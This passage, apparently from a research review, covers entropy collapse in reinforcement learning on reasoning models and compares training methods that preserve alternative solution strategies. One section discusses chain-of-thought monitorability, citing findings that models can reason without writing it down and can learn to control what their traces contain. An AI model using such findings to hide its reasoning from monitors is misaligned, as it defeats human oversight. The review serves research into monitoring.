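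Sion draws three distinctions that also apply to the other two studies. A model's activations can contain information about an alternative that the model has not worked through. The model may also work through an alternative without this affecting its choice. Finally, a probe may miss an alternative that is present in a form it cannot read. Zur and colleagues' comparison with Gemma partly addresses the risk of reading the answer from the text, and their steering test shows that changing activations can change the outcome, but neither experiment shows that the model was comparing its options.

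### Whether lower entropy makes oversight harder

Monitorability is how well others can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it in terms of the system's actions, its outputs and any other available evidence, so a written trace is only one part. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

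OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their traces contain. Models with lower perplexity before further training were better at unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over their traces. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

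The finding about perplexity suggests that more of the relevant reasoning may take place in activations, where resampling the text can reveal its effects but not its content. The finding is not evidence that lower entropy at forks hides alternatives, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, not how certain it is at a fork. For example, a model that perfectly predicts the odds of a fair coin still has an entropy of 0.693 nats at each toss.

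None of these studies changed the entropy at forks and then measured how well an overseer did. The argument that lower entropy makes oversight harder is therefore still indirect, and there is a reasonable argument against it.

A more predictable model should be easier to audit. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action in 0.5% of runs. A tester needs 598 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, while a million runs by users would produce about 5,000 of them. If the model always did the same thing with the same input, one run per input would be enough, and investigators could reproduce an incident exactly. The advantage is smaller if slight changes in wording change the model's behaviour, because the tester must then try many inputs instead of many samples.

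*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) offers some indirect support for this view. It describes a method of training models to write traces that are more informative about their outputs. The method improved monitoring for three models whose traces had become less useful, and helped monitors predict unsafe responses from other models. It rewards the mutual information between trace and output, which is high only if the outputs vary and the trace predicts them. Mutual information can be high even when entropy at forks is also high. For example, a model could be undecided between two causes of a crash, choose one, explain the choice clearly, and then act as its trace suggested. The trace would predict the output well even though the trace itself was hard to predict.

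Low entropy could also remove a useful warning sign, which is disagreement between samples. The star-graph experiments showed that training can make a model very confident in a wrong branch. If a model divides its attempts equally between two answers, ten samples will include both 99.8% of the time, which gives the overseer a reason to look more closely. If it gives one answer 99% of the time, ten samples will include both only about 10% of the time, so the overseer will usually see all ten agree even when that answer is wrong.

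Both arguments can be right because they concern different tasks. Consistency helps an overseer predict what the model will do, while disagreement between samples helps an overseer judge whether the model's conclusion is sound.

A direct test would compare two equally accurate models that differ in entropy at forks that researchers have confirmed by replacing tokens. Overseers would receive either one trace or a set of continuations, and the test would count how many wrong conclusions and unwanted actions they caught. It would have to measure their judgments as well as what they could see, because reviewers can misjudge an analysis even when they have the relevant material. In Li, Ma and colleagues' study of software security, a panel of three language models had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference solution, but graded one model's analyses correctly only 42% of the time. Giving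 every analysis the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time.

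## Trials of methods that keep alternatives open

Comparing how well overseers handle varied and narrow models requires a varied model that is also accurate. Researchers have proposed many ways to train one, each based on an assumed cause of the narrowing. If alternatives disappear at a few tokens, protecting those tokens should preserve the alternatives. If they disappear because training continues on problems the model already solves, skipping those problems should work, and nobody would need to find the tokens.

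### Rewarding entropy everywhere

The simplest remedy is to add a bonus for token entropy to the training objective. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added bonuses of different sizes to GRPO and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Weight of the entropy bonus | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
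|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6% | 57.4% |
| 0.0001 | 48.2% | 56.7% |
| 0.001 | 21.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.002 | 23.3% | 50.4% |
| 0.005 | 29.0% | 47.0% |

The smallest entropy bonus made little difference, and the larger ones made entropy explode and accuracy fall. *What Broke & Why* also found no stable setting, and attributes this to the bonus staying fixed while the pressure towards collapse varies during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* describes a bonus that is adjusted during training and keeps entropy above 0.37 nats, the model's average before training.

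Even an adjustable entropy bonus rewards nonsense as well as sensible alternatives. If a model moves 5% of its probability from a near-certain token to 1,000 irrelevant ones, entropy at that position rises to about 0.54 nats, not far below the 0.693 nats of an even choice between two good methods. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the bonus made words such as "cost" and "fine" more likely in places where they made no sense.

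### Letting unlikely tokens rise faster

DAPO's clip-higher setting is based on the idea that alternatives disappear because unlikely tokens can't gain probability fast enough. Under the standard 20% limit, a token with a 1% probability can rise to about 1.2% in one batch, so it needs at least 17 batches to reach 20%. Under clip-higher's 28% limit, it needs at least 13. Neither limit affects a token that already has a 90% probability.

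The limit matters only if the developer makes several updates from each batch of answers, because the probabilities have not yet changed at the first update. Huang and colleagues tested both one and eight updates per batch. With eight, clip-higher raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy from 51.1% to 56.2% and its best pass@8 on AIME 2025 from 48.3% to 57.4%. Plain GRPO with one update per batch reached 57.4% and 57.9%, so this model did not need clip-higher when every update used fresh answers. With Qwen2.5-32B, however, clip-higher reached 51.5% and plain GRPO with fresh answers only 48.6%.

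All these scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks, which inflates the results for every method. In *What Broke & Why*, clip-higher delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it.

### Restraining the tokens that lower entropy

Under Cui and colleagues' covariance account, a method could target only the few tokens whose updates lower entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method discards the updates from a small share of these tokens. Their KL-Cov method keeps the updates but, according to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), penalises the model when its predictions at these positions move away from the predictions of the version that wrote the answers.

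Yu and colleagues tested whether such methods preserve different ways of solving a problem. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on the same 8,000 problems with six methods. A language model grouped the correct solutions by main strategy, and people audited the grouping. In the table, "Strategies kept" is the effective number of strategies as a percentage of the base model's, and accuracy is for greedy decoding on MATH-500. Each cell gives the result for the 3-billion-parameter model first and the 7-billion-parameter model second.

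| Method | Strategies kept | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100%, 100% | 48.6%, 36.0% | 92.8%, 94.8% |
| GRPO | 94.2%, 89.6% | 63.8%, 71.8% | 93.0%, 93.0% |
| DAPO (includes clip-higher) | 91.1%, 88.8% | 64.4%, 77.2% | 91.2%, 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0%, 93.5% | 65.4%, 72.8% | 93.2%, not reported |
| KL-Cov | 94.8%, 92.3% | 62.6%, 68.6% | 93.6%, 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9%, 96.2% | 61.4%, 73.2% | 93.2%, 94.8% |
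| GTPO | 83.7%, 85.9% | 61.0%, 71.0% | 85.6%, 89.6% |

Every method reduced variety, but usually only modestly. If a base model divides its correct solutions evenly between two strategies, keeping 89.6% of the effective number of strategies means a split of about 73 to 27.

DAPO kept slightly fewer strategies than GRPO at both sizes, even though it gives unlikely tokens more freedom. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov kept slightly more than GRPO. KL-Cov kept 0.6 and 2.7 percentage points more at the two sizes, but its accuracy was 1.2 and 3.2 points lower. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

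EP-GRPO kept the most strategies. It scales the learning signal at each token by the model's uncertainty there, and adds a second signal from comparing the model with a reference version. This result is the trial's best evidence for acting on uncertain tokens, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Yu and Li, two of the trial's three researchers, also helped develop EP-GRPO.

Trained models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64 (rank correlation 0.81 for six small models and 1.0 for five larger ones). Yu and colleagues treat this correlation as exploratory.

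Clip-Cov also failed badly in one run. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as its responses grew to the maximum length and it stopped giving final answers in the required format. (The table's 72.8% is also labelled step 3,600, an unexplained discrepancy.) With nearly every answer wrong, most batches gave no learning signal, and Clip-Cov affected too few tokens to help the model recover.

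### Extra credit for uncertain or planning tokens

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, add a term based on token entropy to each token's score. *PAEC* (2026) notes that training treats this term as a constant, so it doesn't reward the model for becoming more uncertain. Instead, training reinforces a token in a correct answer more strongly if the model was uncertain at that position. This could even reduce entropy there, because it favours the token the model happened to choose.

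Cheng and colleagues aim for longer and deeper reasoning rather than randomness. They report significant gains in pass@k, even at extremely large k, but pass@k alone can't show whether the models also use more methods.

Other methods choose tokens by different criteria. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning* (Wang et al.) strengthens the learning signal for tokens in stock planning phrases, and reports that this significantly outperforms strong baselines. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) most strongly constrains tokens that combine low entropy with high covariance, and leaves high-entropy tokens unconstrained. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) regularises correct answers by an amount that depends on temperature, and reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. If methods with such different targets all help, an improvement from any one of them is weak evidence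 that it targets the tokens responsible.

### Protecting unlikely but plausible tokens

Huang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to training that makes an unusual token less likely when it appears in a failed answer, even if it was a reasonable thing to try. In their example, a model has a 0.97 probability of stating its answer and a 0.03 probability of writing "Wait" and reconsidering.

Their method, low-probability regularization (Lp-Reg), adds a penalty at a token only if three conditions hold:

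1. The token is among the least likely 0.5% or 1% of those in the batch.
2. Its probability is at least 2% of the most likely token's, so the method does not treat it as noise.
3. It appeared in an answer that scored below its group's average.

In the example, the noise threshold is 0.02 × 0.97 ≈ 0.019, so "Wait" qualifies. The penalty is KL(target ∥ model). The target is the model's own distribution with the noise removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. KL divergence in this direction heavily penalises dropping a token that the target includes.

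The table compares methods on Qwen3-14B with one update per batch. Pass@8 is the best value each run reached on AIME 2025.

| Method | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Pass@8, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 57.9% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 50.4% | 48.1% |
| Training on the top 20% of tokens by entropy | 57.5% | 57.4% |
| Lp-Reg | 60.2% | 65.0% |

Lp-Reg improved pass@8 without lowering single-attempt accuracy. It also led in tests on a Llama model and on code and science questions. With eight updates per batch, however, its AIME 2025 pass@8 was 52.4%, below clip-higher (57.4%) and KL-Cov (58.7%).

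The most relevant test for forking tokens applied the same penalty to different groups of tokens. Protecting the least likely 1% of tokens helped, while protecting the 1% with the highest entropy did not improve accuracy and ended in entropy collapse. Huang and colleagues found that the high-entropy group consisted mostly of uninformative tokens such as "times" and "sqrt", while the unlikely group often included "But", "Let" and "Perhaps". Entropy in the "Wait" example is only 0.13 nats, so the top-20% cutoff in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* would miss it, just as it would miss the dropped minus sign.

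The experiment shows that the choice of tokens matters, but the published formula doesn't fully explain why. With one update per batch, the target comes from the current model, so removing noise tokens that hold 1% of the probability raises the target for "Wait" only from 3% to 3.03%. Without the noise filter, the target would equal the model's own distribution and the penalty would be zero, yet entropy exploded and accuracy collapsed when Huang and colleagues removed the filter. Their code may estimate the divergence from the sampled token alone, which would raise that token's probability much more strongly.

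Lp-Reg can't protect an alternative that has already become very rare. If the most likely token has a probability of 90%, the method treats any token below 1.8% as noise. Some of the first moves that Zhou and Li's puzzle model stopped making would probably fall below that threshold.

### Skipping problems the model can already solve

Chen and colleagues assume that overtraining on solved problems causes the loss, so their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, ignores individual tokens and decides how much to learn from each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, raising p slightly changes pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) per unit. The method averages this value over the likely range of p, given how many of eight answers were correct. With k = 16, as in their main experiment, the weights are:

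| Correct answers out of 8 | Weight of the problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 or more | 0 (skipped) |

A problem with no correct answers thus gets about 32 times the weight of a problem with three, and the model learns from it only by making its wrong answers less likely.

Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compare the method with simpler ways to reduce overtraining. All the trained versions learned more strongly from wrong answers than from right ones. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

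| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5%, 96.2% | 28.5%, 78.5% | 24.4%, 80.9% | 7.4%, 53.3% |
| All problems, 20 epochs | 76.5%, 94.4% | 38.5%, 73.7% | 38.9%, 77.9% | 9.7%, 53.3% |
| All problems, 5 epochs | 74.0%, 96.6% | 36.3%, 77.4% | 36.0%, 79.4% | 9.1%, 53.3% |
| Skip problems with 6 or more correct | 73.6%, 96.0% | 37.9%, 77.2% | 35.0%, 80.8% | 9.7%, 53.3% |
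| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6%, 96.6% | 37.1%, 78.5% | 37.1%, 81.1% | 9.9%, 63.3% |

Gating matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. Compared with standard GRPO, it lowered pass@1 by 1.9 points on MATH-500, 2.5 on OlympiadBench and 0.9 on AIME.

The simpler changes support Chen and colleagues' explanation better than gating does, because they alter less. Stopping after five epochs or skipping nearly solved problems recovered most of the lost pass@256 on average. Gating's large lead on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. The scoring also counted a response as correct if any of its boxed answers matched, so a model that boxes several candidates gets more than one try per response.

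### Rewarding coverage and variety

Developers can also train directly on pass@k, which shifts effort toward problems the model rarely solves. By the same formula, at k = 8, a small increase in solve rate counts about 90 times as much on a problem the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time.

Training on pass@k encourages a model to vary its method when it can't predict which one a problem needs. In the earlier example, method A solves 80 of 100 problems and method B solves 50, including 15 that A can't. The best mixture for pass@2 chooses A three-quarters of the time. Compared with always choosing A, this raises pass@2 from 80% to 83.75% but lowers pass@1 from 80% to 72.5%. If A solved every problem, training on pass@k wouldn't encourage the model to keep using B.

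A larger reward for rare correct answers would favour less common methods. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, seven by method A and one by method B. Standard GRPO gives every answer a score of zero. If a developer divides the reward for each answer by the number of answers that use the same method, each method A answer gets a reward of 1/7 and the method B answer gets 1. After GRPO normalises these rewards, each method A answer scores −0.38 and the method B answer scores +2.65, so training moves probability towards the rarer method.

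The result depends on how the developer judges whether two methods differ. Lee and colleagues found that standard text-distance measures could count a reworded solution as a different one, so a reward based on such a measure could teach a model to rephrase the same solution. Encouraging an alternative method that is less reliable than the first will usually lower pass@1.

DARLING is a training method that rewards quality and diversity together, and it has been tested outside mathematics on 10,000 requests from chatbot users. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that it outperformed GRPO on both quality and diversity for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, across a range of sampling temperatures. The researchers measured variety in meaning separately from variety in wording, and both kinds increased. These results count against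 the idea that more variety always lowers quality. But varied replies to open requests don't show that a model considers several explanations when a question has one right answer.

### Changing the output without retraining

Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of a model produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either. The merged model is meant to keep the late version's accuracy and some of the early version's variety, as averaging some layers did in Zhou and Li's Countdown test. Varying the first token of an answer also needs no retraining, but in Nguyen and colleagues' tests it recovered only about as much of the lost pass@k as raising the temperature did.

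A user can also ask for several answers in one response, with a probability for each, and then pick one at random. The model can use its earlier answers to avoid repeating itself, which isn't possible across separate samples. This should help most when the model can still produce the alternatives but rarely gives them first. However, the probabilities it writes may not match how often it would give each answer when asked for only one. The model may also invent weak alternatives to fill the list. In Countdown, a simpler request for a different valid method helped only slightly.

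### Starting from a more confident model

If RLVR needs uncertainty to explore, a model that starts with higher entropy should gain more from it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, tested this by changing pretraining. Standard pretraining is equivalent to rewarding the correct next token by 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives it. They changed the reward to

reward = (1/π)^((1 − π)^β)

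Setting β = 0 gives standard pretraining. For a token with probability 0.5, the reward is 2 at β = 0, about 2.28 at β = −0.25 and about 1.63 at β = 0.5. A negative β therefore makes the model more confident, and a positive β makes it less confident.

The models were trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion more with a greater share of reasoning, and finally with GRPO using clip-higher. At both 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, the more confident version scored higher than the less confident one on average accuracy, majority voting and pass@64. The less confident version's entropy soon collapsed during reinforcement learning, and its answers became much shorter.

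Starting with high average entropy therefore did not prevent collapse or improve coverage. But the lower-entropy versions were already better at knowledge and reasoning tasks before reinforcement learning, so their later lead may come from that advantage rather than from lower entropy. Average entropy is also a poor measure of uncertainty at forks.

In another setting, Wu and colleagues penalised only tokens outside the 100 most likely. This prevented entropy collapse and gave the best results on the 10-billion-parameter model. It did well because it removed unlikely tokens without forcing the model to choose among the leading ones, which fits Huang and colleagues' results. A token like "Wait" at 3% would not be penalised, because at most 33 tokens can have a probability that high.

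### Do the remedies need to target forks?

Methods that act on whole problems seem to preserve coverage about as well as methods that act on tokens. On MATH-500, Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had a pass@64 of 94.8% after gating, compared with 94.0% for its base model. In Yu and colleagues' trial, the two best token methods at that size reached 94.8% and 94.0%, compared with 94.8% for the base model. The two trials used different base models and training data, and no trial has compared the two approaches on one model with the same budget.

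If such a comparison confirmed the similarity, it would weaken the case for intervening at special tokens. Forks could still be important, because skipping a solved problem also cancels the updates to any forks in its answers. Developers could then protect forks this way without having to locate them.

The evidence against using high entropy to choose which tokens to target is more direct. Huang and colleagues' penalty helped when applied to unlikely tokens but failed when applied to high-entropy ones. In the same study, training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy matched plain GRPO on Qwen3-14B, but on a Llama model it scored 30.8%, compared with 36.1% for plain GRPO. EP-GRPO's results favor using entropy, so it may still be useful as one signal among several.

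Only Yu and colleagues' trial counted different strategies for solving a problem. Most of the others measured just pass@k. Yu and colleagues' count covers only correct, finished solutions, so it doesn't show whether alternatives stay open within a single trace, which is what an overseer usually reads.
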